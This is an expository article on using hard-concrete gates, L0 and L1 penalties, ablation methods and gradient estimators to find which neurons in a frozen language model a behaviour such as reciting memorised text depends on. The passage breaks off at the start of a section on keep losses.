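# Hard-concrete gates and sparsity penalties for selecting neurons in trained networks

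## What does it mean to select the neurons behind a behaviour?

A hard-concrete gate is a learned random switch on one unit of a neural network. Researchers use these gates to find which parts of a trained language model a particular behaviour depends on. They put a gate on every candidate unit, keep the model's weights fixed, and train the gates with a penalty for open gates. They then select the units whose gates stay open. The technique comes from network pruning, which removes parts of a network to make it smaller. Simpler alternatives give each unit an importance score and select the units with the highest scores.

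Language models can reproduce passages of their training data nearly word for word, including private contact details. *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* (Chang, Thomason and Jia, 2023) suggests that someone who knew which units produce such a passage could modify those units to make the model forget it. But "the units that produce the passage" can be defined in several ways, and these definitions do not all pick out the same units.

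### Neurons and their output vectors

A transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a vector of numbers for each one. Every layer adds to that vector twice. An attention block brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward layer then works on each token's vector separately, in two steps:

$$h = \sigma(Wx), \qquad o = Vh.$$

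Here $x$ is the incoming vector, $W$ and $V$ are weight matrices, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function applied to each entry separately. The hidden vector $h$ is longer than $x$. In the smallest GPT-2 model, $h$ has 3,072 entries and $x$ has 768. A neuron is one entry of $h$, and the number $h_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$.

Multiplying $V$ by $h$ amounts to adding up the columns of $V$, each weighted by one activation. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, therefore write the layer's output as

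$$o = \sum_i h_i v_i,$$

where $v_i$ is the $i$-th column. (Bias terms, which belong to no neuron, drop out of the formula.) Training fixes $v_i$ once and for all, while $h_i$ changes from token to token. So a neuron can affect the rest of the model in only one way, by adding more or less of its own output vector.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue for using the entries of $h$ as the units rather than the entries of $o$, because the nonlinearity acts on $h$ entry by entry, which pushes training to align meaningful features with single entries. No such pressure applies to $o$, where every entry mixes contributions from all the neurons.

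The smallest GPT-2 has 36,864 neurons across 12 layers. Pythia-6.9B, an open research model, has 32 layers of 16,384 neurons, or 524,288 in total. Each neuron also has a separate activation at every token. Chang and colleagues average over tokens to get one score per neuron, whereas Arora, Wu and colleagues treat the same neuron at two positions as two units, which multiplies the number of candidates by the length of the text.

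### Turning a behaviour into a number

None of the methods can work with "the model recites this passage" as it stands. They need a quantity to compute. For memorised text, Chang and colleagues split a sequence into a prefix $p$, which serves as the prompt, and a suffix $s$ of $T$ tokens, which the model should continue with. For the Pythia models the prefix has 32 tokens and the suffix 48. The behaviour is then a low value of the loss

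$$\ell = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log P(s_t \mid p, s_{<t}),$$

the average negative log-probability of each correct token given everything before it. A model that gives every suffix token a probability of 0.99 has a loss of about 0.01, and at a probability of 0.5 the loss is about 0.69.

Other behaviours need other quantities. For subject-verb agreement, Arora, Wu and colleagues feed the model "The parents" and take the difference between the logits (the raw scores before conversion to probabilities) of "are" and "is". This choice narrows the behaviour, because no method that uses the difference will select a neuron that raises both logits equally by making the model expect a verb. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) compares the altered model's predictions with those of the intact model instead of with correct answers. On that measure, an intervention that corrects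 a mistake counts as damage.

### Taking a neuron away

Ablating a neuron means overwriting its activation with a replacement value and running the rest of the model as usual. There are three common replacements.

- **Zero.** The term $h_i v_i$ disappears from the sum.
- **The mean.** The neuron takes its average activation over some dataset, whatever the current input.
- **A value from another input.** The experimenter runs the model on a second text, stores the neuron's activation, and inserts it into the run on the first.

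The third option allows finer control because the experimenter chooses the second text. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompt "The Colosseum is in" as an example. Substituting activations from "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark but keeps the language and the fact that the sentence is about a location. If replacing a unit's activation damages the output, this suggests that the unit processes information about the landmark, whereas zeroing the unit can cause damage by removing any or all of these kinds of information.

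A deeper problem with setting a neuron to zero is that zero can itself act as a signal. If a neuron's activation is normally near 3, a zero may affect later layers as a strong and unusual input. Li and Janson call this spoofing, and distinguish it from deletion, the loss of information that an ablation is supposed to measure. They searched for the constant that does the least harm to each attention head and feed-forward block of GPT-2 small, on a task of completing sentences with the right name. For the median component, this constant caused 11.1% of the damage that zero caused. Both constants remove all information about the input, so the extra damage from zero is due to spoofing.

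GPT-2 may be an unusually bad case, though. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares the accuracy drops caused by zero and mean ablation in several models. The drops correlate at 0.988 or more in Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral, where mean activations are close to zero, but at only 0.541 in GPT-2, where they are often further from zero. Mean ablation has also been criticised, because setting every neuron to its mean at once may create a combination of activations that the model never produces on real text.

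### The keep test and the removal test

We can test the claim that a behaviour depends on a set $S$ of neurons in two ways. In the keep test, we ablate every neuron outside $S$ and see whether the behaviour survives, which tests whether $S$ is sufficient. In the removal test, we ablate only the neurons in $S$ and see whether the behaviour breaks, which tests whether $S$ is necessary.

Both can go on a common scale. Let $m(S)$ be a measure of the behaviour, such as the logit difference, when only the neurons in $S$ run normally. Let $N$ be the set of all neurons and $\varnothing$ the empty set. Following the scheme that Arora, Wu and colleagues use,

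$$\text{keep}(S) = \frac{m(S) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{removal}(S) = \frac{m(N \setminus S) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

A perfect selection has a keep score of 1, since it includes every neuron the behaviour needs, and a removal score of 0, since the behaviour disappears without it. The removal test also needs a control, because removing enough neurons of any kind will hurt a model. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, ablate a random set of the same size from outside the selection and count only the extra damage that ablating the selection causes.

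The keep test and the removal test can disagree, even with only two neurons, A and B. Suppose each neuron writes the needed information and either one suffices (an OR arrangement). The selection {A} passes the keep test but fails the removal test, because B still produces the behaviour when A is removed. Now suppose the behaviour needs both neurons (an AND arrangement). Then {A} passes the removal test, because removing A destroys the behaviour, but it fails the keep test, because A alone cannot produce the behaviour.

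Real models contain something like the OR arrangement. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup attention heads, which take over a task only when the heads that normally do it stop working. In one measurement they cite, the backup heads compensated for about 70% of the lost contribution. A test that removed the original heads would then show only about 30% of their normal contribution.

The keep test can also mislead. In a robustness check with zero ablation, *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) reports that keeping only one set of attention heads in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model retained 69.9% of the full model's accuracy, but removing those heads lowered accuracy by only 5.6%. According to the paper, a high keep score under zero ablation can reflect redundancy or the silencing of other heads that had been interfering.

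### Too many subsets

Trying every selection and taking the smallest one that passes both tests is infeasible. Each neuron is either in or out, so $n$ neurons have $2^n$ subsets. For the 36,864 neurons of the smallest GPT-2, that number has about 11,100 digits. Even if we fix the selection at exactly 1% of the neurons, the number of candidates still has roughly 900 digits, and testing each one requires at least one run of the model.

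The search would be easy if the effects of single neurons simply added up, since $n$ measurements would then settle everything. AND and OR arrangements are exactly the cases where they do not add up, which is why Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, put the price of a complete causal account at $2^n$ forward passes. (A forward pass is one run of the model from input to output; a backward pass computes the gradient, the rate at which the output quantity changes with each activation.)

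Greedy search, which decides on one unit at a time, does not avoid this problem. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an AND pair in a run where both units start out corrupted. Restoring the first unit changes nothing because its partner is still corrupted, so the algorithm discards it as irrelevant. Restoring the second then changes the output, so the search keeps only the second unit.

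### Scoring neurons one at a time

An attribution ranking assigns each neuron a score $A(i)$ and selects the highest-scoring neurons, for instance the top 0.5% in each layer, instead of searching over subsets. Four scores recur in the literature.

The cheapest is the size of what the neuron writes. Its contribution to the layer's output is $h_i v_i$, and the length of that vector, averaged over the suffix, is

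$$A_{\text{act}}(i) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} |h_{i,t}|\,\lVert v_i \rVert.$$

One forward pass gives every activation and therefore every score. But the formula does not include the loss, so a neuron that writes a vector with a large norm still ranks high even if that vector does not affect the next-token prediction.

Leave-one-out goes straight to the loss. It zeroes a single neuron and records the change:

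$$A_{\text{loo}}(i) = \ell_{\text{without } i} - \ell.$$

Applying the removal test to one neuron at a time takes $n$ forward passes for $n$ neurons, plus one for the intact model. On Pythia-6.9B, that means more than half a million passes for a single memorised sequence. The test also misses redundant neurons. If either of two neurons is enough to produce the behaviour, removing one alone has no effect, so both score zero.

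A gradient can approximate all of these measurements together. Let $m$ be a quantity that is high when the behaviour is present, such as $-\ell$, and let $h'_i$ be the replacement value. Input times gradient is

$$A_{\text{I×G}}(i) = (h_i - h'_i)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial h_i},$$

the change that would follow if $m$ were a straight line in $h_i$. One forward and one backward pass score every neuron, with one more forward pass if $h'_i$ comes from another input.

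The straight line estimates changes in $m$ poorly where $m$ has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The function rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and stays flat after that. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so $x$ gets no credit for the rise from 0 to 1, even though it caused all of it. Well-memorised text presents much the same problem, because a probability already close to 1 hardly responds to small changes.

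Their remedy, integrated gradients (IG), accumulates the gradient along a path from a baseline to the actual value. In the example the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 over the second, which gives $2 \times 0.5 = 1$, the full change. Chang and colleagues apply the idea to neurons by scaling a layer's hidden vector up from zero:

$$A_{\text{IG}}(i) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_{i,t}\int_0^1 \left.\frac{\partial P_t(z)}{\partial z_i}\right|_{z=\alpha h_t} d\alpha,$$

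where $P_t(z)$ is the probability of the correct token $s_t$ when $z$ stands in for the layer's hidden vector at that step. A computer replaces the integral with a sum over $r$ points, each of which takes a forward and a backward pass. The total depends on how many paths there are. Arora, Wu and colleagues manage with 10 backward passes in their set-up. Chang and colleagues use a separate path for each layer and each suffix token, so 20 points, 32 layers and 48 tokens come to 30,720 gradient evaluations, though they can run many of these in one batch.

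Along each path the IG scores add up exactly to the total change in the output, but they can still give no credit to a variable the output depends on. Sundararajan and colleagues also consider $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of $(0,0)$ and an input of $(1,3)$. IG credits the whole change to $x_1$ and nothing to $x_2$, even though setting $x_2$ to zero also brings the output to zero. Leave-one-out gives both variables a score of 1. Both answers are defensible, but you can't tell from either set of scores that the two variables work only as a pair.

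### Learning the whole selection at once

Mask learning makes the search over subsets smooth enough for gradient descent. A mask $z$ holds one number between 0 and 1 for every neuron, and the model runs with $z_i h_i$ in place of $h_i$. Each entry is a gate that leaves the neuron unchanged at 1 and ablates it to zero at 0. Training minimises $\ell(z) + \lambda\,C(z)$, where $C$ is a penalty on open gates and $\lambda$ sets how much that penalty weighs against the behaviour. The model's weights stay frozen, so training can only choose among the neurons the model already has. Each training step takes one forward and one backward pass, however many neurons there are, and adjusts every gate given the current values of all the others. The method may therefore find AND pairs that a score per neuron can miss. Gradient descent may leave a gate at 0.4, which neither selects the neuron nor rejects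 it. The hard-concrete distribution addresses this by making each gate a random variable that can equal exactly 0 or exactly 1.

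## How does a hard-concrete gate switch a neuron off?

Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, introduced the hard-concrete distribution as a way to make networks smaller. They wanted to train a network while charging a fixed price for every weight in use. If $\theta$ is the list of all $n$ weights and $E(\theta)$ is the average error on the training data, the cost to minimise is

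$$E(\theta) + \lambda\,\lVert\theta\rVert_0,$$

where the L0 norm $\lVert\theta\rVert_0$ is the number of weights that differ from zero. With $\lambda = 0.01$, a weight has to lower the error by more than 0.01 to be worth keeping. AIC and BIC, two older formulas for choosing between statistical models of different sizes, correspond to particular values of $\lambda$.

Gradient descent cannot minimise this objective because the penalty counts non-zero weights. The count stays the same while a weight shrinks from 0.5 to 0.001, and drops by one when the weight reaches exactly zero. The penalty's gradient with respect to a weight is therefore zero when the weight is non-zero and undefined when it is zero. The only exact alternative is to try all $2^n$ combinations of zero and non-zero weights.

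Louizos and colleagues first move the on/off decision out of the weights. They write each weight as $\theta_j = \tilde\theta_j z_j$, where $\tilde\theta_j$ is an ordinary non-zero number and the gate $z_j$ is 0 or 1. The L0 norm is then the number of open gates. Next they make the gates random. Gate $j$ is open with probability $\pi_j$, and the new cost is the average over all the masks that could come up:

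$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[E(\tilde\theta \odot z)\big] + \lambda \sum_j \pi_j,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Unlike a gate that is either 0 or 1, a probability can change by small steps. Li and Ji (2019), in *L0-ARM*, point out that an average over masks can never be lower than the cost of the best single mask. It equals that cost when each $\pi_j$ is 0 or 1 in the pattern of the best mask, so nothing is lost by searching over probabilities.

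The penalty is now easy to differentiate, since its gradient with respect to each $\pi_j$ is $\lambda$. The error term is harder because it averages over $2^n$ masks, and each mask needs its own run of the network. In practice we can only sample a few masks and estimate the gradient from those.

### Gradients through a coin flip

REINFORCE, a general method for this kind of problem, estimates the gradient by multiplying each sample's loss by the derivative of that sample's log-probability with respect to the parameter. Take one gate that is open with probability $\pi = \sigma(\phi)$, where $\phi$ is the learned parameter. (From here on, $\sigma$ is the logistic sigmoid, $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$.) If $f(z)$ is the loss with the gate at $z$, the estimate is $f(z)(z - \pi)$. Suppose $\pi = 0.5$ and the loss is 1.0 with the gate open and 1.1 with it closed. The estimate is then $0.5$ when the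 gate is open and $-0.55$ when it is closed. These average to the correct gradient, $-0.025$, but each sample is at least twenty times too large and half of them have the wrong sign. With thousands of gates, the other gates also change the loss from sample to sample, which adds more noise. Louizos and colleagues note that the usual remedies for this variance need auxiliary models or several evaluations of the network.

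The straight-through estimator samples the gate as 0 or 1 in the forward pass, with probability $\pi$ of drawing 1. In the backward pass it ignores the sampling and passes the gate's gradient to $\pi$ as if the two were equal. This takes little compute, but the resulting gradient is biased. Suppose the loss is $f(z) = (1-z)^2$, which is 1 when the gate is closed and 0 when it is open. Raising $\pi$ by 0.01 always lowers the average loss by 0.01, so the true gradient with respect to $\pi$ is $-1$. The straight-through estimator instead uses the slope of $f$ at the sampled value, which is $-2$ at $z=0$ and $0$ at $z=1$. At $\pi = 0.9$ its average is $0.1 \times (-2) = -0.2$, a fifth of the true value. The error arises because the slope depends on the loss for partly open gates, which never occur in the true objective.

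A third option is to sample each gate from the concrete distribution (short for "continuous relaxation of discrete") instead of making it exactly 0 or 1. This distribution is smooth on the interval between 0 and 1, with most of its mass near the two ends. Gradients can pass through such a gate, but its value never equals 0, only something close like 0.0001, so no unit drops out completely during training.

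The straight-through estimator is still used despite its bias. In *DPMA*, Irureta, Imaz and colleagues (2026) compress mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks called experts and use only a few of them for each token. They start with hard-concrete gates on the experts, then switch to a straight-through estimator in a second stage, where they need to select an exact number of experts.

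### Building the gate

The hard-concrete gate starts from the concrete distribution and adds exact zeros and ones. Sampling one takes four steps.

We draw a random number $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and turn it into noise that can take any real value:

$$L = \log u - \log(1-u).$$

This noise has a logistic distribution, which looks like a bell curve with heavier tails. Then we add the gate parameter $\log\alpha$, divide by the temperature $\beta$, and apply the sigmoid:

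$$s = \sigma\!\left(\frac{L + \log\alpha}{\beta}\right).$$

So far this is an ordinary concrete gate. The stretch comes next. It maps the interval from 0 to 1 onto a slightly longer one from $\gamma < 0$ to $\zeta > 1$:

$$\bar s = s(\zeta - \gamma) + \gamma.$$

Finally we clip whatever sticks out at either end:

$$z = \min(1, \max(0, \bar s)).$$

The tutorial *Sparsifying Parametric Models with L0 Regularization* (Botteghi and Fasel, 2024) explains why the noise is logistic. The sum $L + \log\alpha$ is positive with probability exactly $\sigma(\log\alpha)$, or $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$. Replacing the last three steps with the rule "open if the sum is positive" would therefore make the gate a coin flip, with odds of $\alpha$ to 1 of being open. The sigmoid softens that rule, but as $\beta$ approaches 0 it turns back into a hard switch and the useful gradient disappears.

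Louizos and colleagues set $\beta = 2/3$, on the recommendation of the researchers who introduced the concrete distribution, and $\gamma = -0.1$, $\zeta = 1.1$. Later work has mostly left these values alone. *Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization* (2022) uses the same three numbers, and so do Irureta and colleagues. With them, five draws of $u$ for a gate with $\log\alpha = 0$ give the following:

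| $u$ | $s$ | $\bar s$ after stretching | $z$ after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.036 | −0.057 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.219 | 0.163 | 0.163 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.781 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
| 0.9 | 0.964 | 1.057 | 1 |

At $u = 0.1$, the hard-concrete gate blocks the neuron's activation completely, whereas a plain concrete gate would let through 3.6% of it. At $u = 0.9$, the hard-concrete gate leaves the activation unchanged. Clipping at 0 would be enough to switch neurons off, but Louizos and colleagues also clip at 1 because they want the gate to resemble an on/off switch rather than scale the activation by degrees.

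The stretch-and-clip recipe works with any continuous distribution for which we can compute the probability of falling below 0 or above 1. Earlier work clipped Gaussian noise in the same way. But a concrete variable at these settings can concentrate near both ends of its range, so it approximates a binary variable better than a Gaussian, which has a single peak.

### How often is the gate closed?

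The sampled gate is non-zero exactly when $\bar s > 0$, which means

$$s > \frac{-\gamma}{\zeta - \gamma}.$$

For the usual constants the right-hand side is $0.1/1.2 = 1/12$. Both sides lie between 0 and 1, so we can undo the sigmoid. Its inverse takes $p$ to $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which turns $1/12$ into $\log(1/11)$ and, in general, turns the right-hand side into $\log(-\gamma/\zeta)$. The condition becomes

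$$L > \beta\log\frac{-\gamma}{\zeta} - \log\alpha.$$

Only $L$ is random here. Because $L = \log\frac{u}{1-u}$, we have $L \le c$ exactly when $u \le \sigma(c)$, and a uniform $u$ does that with probability $\sigma(c)$. The probability that $L$ exceeds $c$ is therefore $1 - \sigma(c) = \sigma(-c)$, and

$$P(z \neq 0) = \sigma\!\left(\log\alpha - \beta\log\frac{-\gamma}{\zeta}\right).$$

(The tutorial by Botteghi and Fasel prints the last term as $\log(\gamma/\zeta)$, without the minus sign, which would be the logarithm of a negative number.) The same argument at the upper end gives

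$$P(z = 1) = \sigma\!\left(\log\alpha - \beta\log\frac{1-\gamma}{\zeta-1}\right).$$

With the usual constants, $\beta \log 11 = 1.599$, so the two formulas reduce to $P(z \neq 0) = \sigma(\log\alpha + 1.599)$ and $P(z=1) = \sigma(\log\alpha - 1.599)$. An untrained gate with $\log\alpha = 0$ is exactly 0 with probability 0.17, exactly 1 with probability 0.17, and in between with probability 0.66. The gate behaves like a switch only once training has moved $\log\alpha$ well away from zero.

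The sum of these probabilities over all gates is the expected number of gates that are not closed, and it replaces the sum of the $\pi_j$ in the cost:

$$C = \sum_j \sigma\!\left(\log\alpha_j - \beta\log\frac{-\gamma}{\zeta}\right).$$

This penalty is smooth in every $\log\alpha_j$ and requires no sampling to compute. It penalizes a gate at 0.02 as much as a gate at 1.

The same penalty has a Bayesian interpretation. Suppose we believe beforehand that each weight is either exactly zero or drawn from a bell curve, a belief called a spike-and-slab prior. Louizos and colleagues show that their objective is close to a standard approximation of Bayesian inference under that prior, with $\lambda$ as the penalty, in information terms, for keeping a weight. The full approximation has another term, which the L0 objective drops, measuring how far the learned gate probabilities have moved from prior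 ones, such as "10% of the gates are open". *Entropy-Regularized Probabilistic Gates for Sparse Model Discovery in Scarce-Data Federated Learning* (2026) derives a term of this kind for hard-concrete gates, with separate parts for the probability mass at 0, the mass at 1, and the values in between.

### Taking the noise out

A random mask is useful while the gates are learning. Afterwards we want one fixed mask. Louizos and colleagues drop the noise and the temperature and keep the stretch and the clip:

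$$\hat z = \min\big(1, \max(0,\ \sigma(\log\alpha)(\zeta-\gamma) + \gamma)\big).$$

This noise-free gate is 0 when $\sigma(\log\alpha) \le 1/12$, or $\log\alpha \le -2.4$. By symmetry, it is 1 when $\log\alpha \ge 2.4$. The table compares it with the sampled gate.

| $\log\alpha$ | $P(z=0)$ | $P(0<z<1)$ | $P(z=1)$ | Noise-free gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.004 | 0 |
| −2.4 | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.02 | 0 |
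| −1.6 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0.17 | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.5 |
| 2.4 | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.004 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 1 |

The difference between the sampled and noise-free gates matters most when $\log\alpha$ is near $-2.4$. The noise-free gate has just closed there, but a sampled gate is still non-zero 31% of the time and on average lets through about a tenth of the neuron's activation. The rest of the mask therefore adapted during training to a network in which this neuron was sometimes present, but the final mask always removes it. This hardly matters for one neuron, but a large group of neurons just below the threshold could together have contributed something that the final network lacks.

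The mismatch comes partly from leaving out $\beta$. *L0onie* (2022), a paper on image compression, uses $\sigma(\log\alpha/\beta)$ in the noise-free formula instead of $\sigma(\log\alpha)$. This gives the median of the sampled gate, because the median draw, $u = 0.5$, makes $L = 0$. The median gate closes at $\log\alpha = -1.6$, where a sampled gate is closed half the time. Between $-2.4$ and $-1.6$, the same trained parameters give a slightly open gate without $\beta$ and a closed gate with it, so two groups counting open gates may count different sets.

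Chang and colleagues avoid this choice when they look for memorised text. They score each neuron by $\sigma(\log\alpha)$ and select a fixed percentage of the neurons in each layer, taking those with the highest scores. Their selection depends only on the order of the gate parameters within a layer, so any increasing function of $\log\alpha$ would select the same neurons.

### What training can learn from a sample

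The reparametrisation trick treats the noise as a separate input $u$. This makes the sampled gate a deterministic function of $\log\alpha$ and $u$, so the gradient of the loss can be backpropagated through the gate to $\log\alpha$. Louizos and colleagues draw only one mask per batch, which saves computation but adds some variance.

When $\bar s$ falls below 0 or above 1, clipping keeps $z$ fixed under small changes in $\log\alpha$, so that sample gives no gradient from the loss. This happens in a third of samples at $\log\alpha = 0$ and in about 92% at $\log\alpha = -4$, while the penalty keeps pushing $\log\alpha$ down at every step, however weakly. A gate that closes early therefore has few chances to reopen. Without noise it would have none, because the clipped function is flat at $-4$ and its gradient is always zero. Averaged over many draws, the noise turns the corners of the clipped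 function into a smooth curve, which is why gradient descent works.

Another objection, from Li and Ji, is that the hard-concrete gate's gradient is biased with respect to the original coin-flip objective, because the gate replaces coin flips with a distribution under which it is often half-open. They return to coin flips and use the unbiased, low-variance estimator from *ARM* (Yin and Zhou, 2018). For each gate, the estimator draws one uniform number $u$ and uses it to set the gate in two masks. The gate is open in mask A if $u < \sigma(\phi)$ and in mask B if $u > \sigma(-\phi)$. The gradient estimate is the loss under B minus the loss under A, times $u - \tfrac12$.

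In the earlier example, with losses of 1.0 and 1.1 and even odds, a draw of $u = 0.8$ opens the gate in B and closes it in A, so the estimate is $(1.0 - 1.1) \times 0.3 = -0.03$. A draw of $u = 0.2$ does the reverse and also gives $-0.03$. The correct value is $-0.025$, and no draw can give the wrong sign, whereas REINFORCE gave either $0.5$ or $-0.55$. With many gates, the loss difference reflects all of them at once, so the estimates are noisier. The method needs one extra forward pass per step. Li and Ji also try a version without the extra pass, which is still unbiased but has higher variance.

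Li and Ji report that their method prunes faster than hard-concrete gates at almost the same accuracy, and that it makes Wide-ResNets, a family of image classifiers, sparse where hard-concrete gates fail to. This seems to conflict with Louizos and colleagues, who reported that the expected amount of computation fell on the same kind of network. Li and Ji train the weights along with the gates, so their results don't show which estimator would pick better neurons in a network with fixed weights.

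*Feature Selection using Stochastic Gates* (2018) clips Gaussian noise instead of logistic noise. Logistic noise has heavy tails, so extreme draws are fairly common and the gradient estimates vary a lot. The paper argues that Gaussian noise makes the selected features more stable. The Gaussian gate gives steadier gradients, but it is less like a coin flip than the logistic gate.

### One gate for a whole neuron

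The objective above has one gate per weight. Louizos and colleagues also let a group of weights share a gate, and used this version in all their experiments. If the group is all of a neuron's outgoing weights, closing the gate removes the neuron. In the feed-forward layer, multiplying every entry of the output vector $v_i$ by $z_i$ has the same effect as multiplying the activation $h_i$ by $z_i$, because both turn $h_i v_i$ into $z_i h_i v_i$. The smallest GPT-2 therefore needs 36,864 gates, one per neuron, instead of about 28 million for every entry of every output vector.

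When weights share a gate, the penalty for that gate is the number of weights in the group times the probability that the gate is not closed. This weighting can determine where a network is pruned. Louizos and colleagues trained a small classifier of handwritten digits with 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 300 and 100 neurons. Each input gate controlled 300 weights, so keeping an input added the most to the penalty. Training kept 219 inputs, 214 neurons in the first hidden layer and all 100 in the second, with a test error of 1.4%. With a separate $\lambda$ for each layer, it kept 266, 88 and 33, with an error of 1.8%. When the candidates are the feed-forward neurons of one language model, every output vector has the same number of weights, so $\lambda$ can absorb the group size and the penalty becomes $\lambda$ times the expected number of neurons whose gates are not closed.

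These experiments trained the weights and the gates together to produce a small network that works, so the remaining weights could compensate for the removed ones. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, a Wide-ResNet with hard-concrete gates had a test error of 3.83%, slightly better than the 3.89% of the same network trained with dropout, which switches off random units during training. That is a good result for compression, but the open gates are poor evidence about the original network, because they mark neurons that are enough for a network that has adapted to having only those neurons. To learn which neurons an existing model relies on, we have to freeze its weights and train only the gates, with [losses suited to that purpose](#how-are-the-gates-trained-on-a-frozen-network).

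### Shrinkage under an L1 penalty

*Learning Efficient Convolutional Networks through Network Slimming* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes a simpler way to learn a mask, without randomness. Liu and colleagues multiply each channel of an image network (the convolutional counterpart of a neuron) by a learned scaling factor and penalise the sum of the factors' absolute values, an L1 penalty. This pushes many factors close to zero. They then remove, for example, the 70% of channels with the smallest factors across the whole network, and train the remaining network further to recover lost accuracy. On CIFAR-10, this cut a network called VGGNet from 20 million parameters to 2.3 million, and test error fell from 6.34% to 6.20%.

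Chang and colleagues adapt the idea to localisation and call it Slimming. They train a mask of factors $m_i$ on the feed-forward neurons of a frozen language model, with $\sum_i |m_i|$ as the penalty. Liu and colleagues point out that in a network that is still training, a factor can shrink while the weights next to it grow, so the output stays the same and the factor's size means little. They avoid this by using the factors in batch normalisation, a layer that rescales activations. Freezing the weights also prevents it, but then the weights cannot adjust to repair damage from pruning.

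An L1 penalty has another effect that an L0 penalty lacks: it shrinks the factors it keeps. Take a single neuron and suppose the loss is $g(1-m)^2$, where $g$ is the damage from removing the neuron completely. With the L1 penalty the cost is

$$g(1-m)^2 + \lambda m.$$

Setting the derivative $-2g(1-m) + \lambda$ to zero gives

$$m = 1 - \frac{\lambda}{2g},$$

or $m = 0$ if $\lambda \geq 2g$. With $g = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0.2$, the best value is 0.8. The neuron is useful, and the penalty still takes away a fifth of its activation, because near $m=1$ the loss is almost flat while the penalty keeps its full slope.

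With an L0 penalty, the loss is $g(1-m)^2$, plus $\lambda$ if $m$ is not zero. The penalty is the same for every nonzero $m$, so the best nonzero value is $m=1$, where the loss is $\lambda$. At $m=0$ the loss is $g$. The neuron therefore stays fully open whenever $g > \lambda$, as it does with the same numbers as before.

Hard-concrete gates behave much like the L0 case here, even though samples are often only partly open. For $g = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0.2$, the expected objective is about 0.37 at $\log\alpha = 0$ and about 0.23 at $\log\alpha = 2.4$. It approaches 0.2 as $\log\alpha$ grows, so gradient descent from $\log\alpha = 0$ opens the gate fully.

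For a weaker neuron with $g = 0.15$ and the same $\lambda$, the L0 cost is lower with the neuron off (0.15) than on (0.2), while the L1 optimum is $m = 0.33$, which leaves the neuron partly on. Chang and colleagues observe that Slimming tends to leave mask values between 0 and 1, whereas at test time a neuron is either fully on or off. They also tried hard-concrete gates because of this mismatch. In the example, training settled on a loss of 0.07. Rounding $m$ up gives a loss of 0 and rounding it down gives 0.15, so either way the final network differs from the one used in training.

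The discrepancy can add up over many neurons. An L1 penalty is the same for one factor at 1 as for ten factors at 0.1, while an L0 penalty is ten times as large for the ten. Suppose a thousand neurons write similar vectors and all end up with factors of 0.1. Together they contribute as much as a hundred fully open neurons. If we keep only the neurons with the largest factors, we lose all of that contribution, even though each factor looked small enough to ignore.

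Exact zeros alone would not prevent this shrinkage. *A Proximal Algorithm for Network Slimming* (2023) alternates gradient descent on the weights and scaling factors with soft thresholding of the factors. Soft thresholding subtracts a fixed amount from the size of every factor and sets a factor to exactly 0 if the subtraction would carry it past zero. This removes small factors completely but still shrinks the large ones.

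Hard-concrete gates can also end training at fractional values, because the noise-free gate is between 0 and 1 whenever its parameter is between $-2.4$ and $2.4$. The user must still round or rank those gates, with the same risk of producing a network whose loss was never computed during training.

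## How are the gates trained on a frozen network?

Training gates on a finished model works like ordinary training, except that only the gate parameters change. The procedure has seven steps.

1. Freeze every weight, attach a gate parameter $\log\alpha_i$ to each candidate unit, and give the parameters a starting value.
2. Take a batch of text that shows the behaviour. Draw a random number $u_i$ for every gate and compute the sampled gates $z_i$ with the stretch-and-clip formula.
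3. Run the model on the batch with $z_i h_i$ in place of $h_i$, and compute the loss.
4. Add the sparsity penalty, which depends only on the gate parameters.
5. Backpropagate to the gate parameters and update them. The gradient passes through the frozen weights without changing them.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 with new random numbers.
7. Remove the noise and read off the result.

We can select the units whose gates are still open after training, in which case the number selected depends on the penalty weight. We can also rank the units by $\log\alpha_i$ and take the top $k$ percent, which fixes the number in advance regardless of how many units the behaviour needs.

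*Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (Voita, Talbot and colleagues, 2019) uses a third rule, besides the noise-free and median gates, to decide which units to keep. It keeps a unit if the unit's gate is more likely to be exactly 1 than exactly 0, which with a symmetric stretch means $\log\alpha > 0$. A gate with $\log\alpha = -1$ is therefore closed under this rule, but lets through 22% of the activation under the noise-free formula.

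The loss in step 3 matters more than any of this because it determines what the selected units have in common. Researchers use three losses, which train the gates to preserve the behaviour with few units, destroy it by closing few units, or change the output by overwriting few units.

### Keeping the behaviour with few units

The keep loss is the one that the earlier sections assumed:

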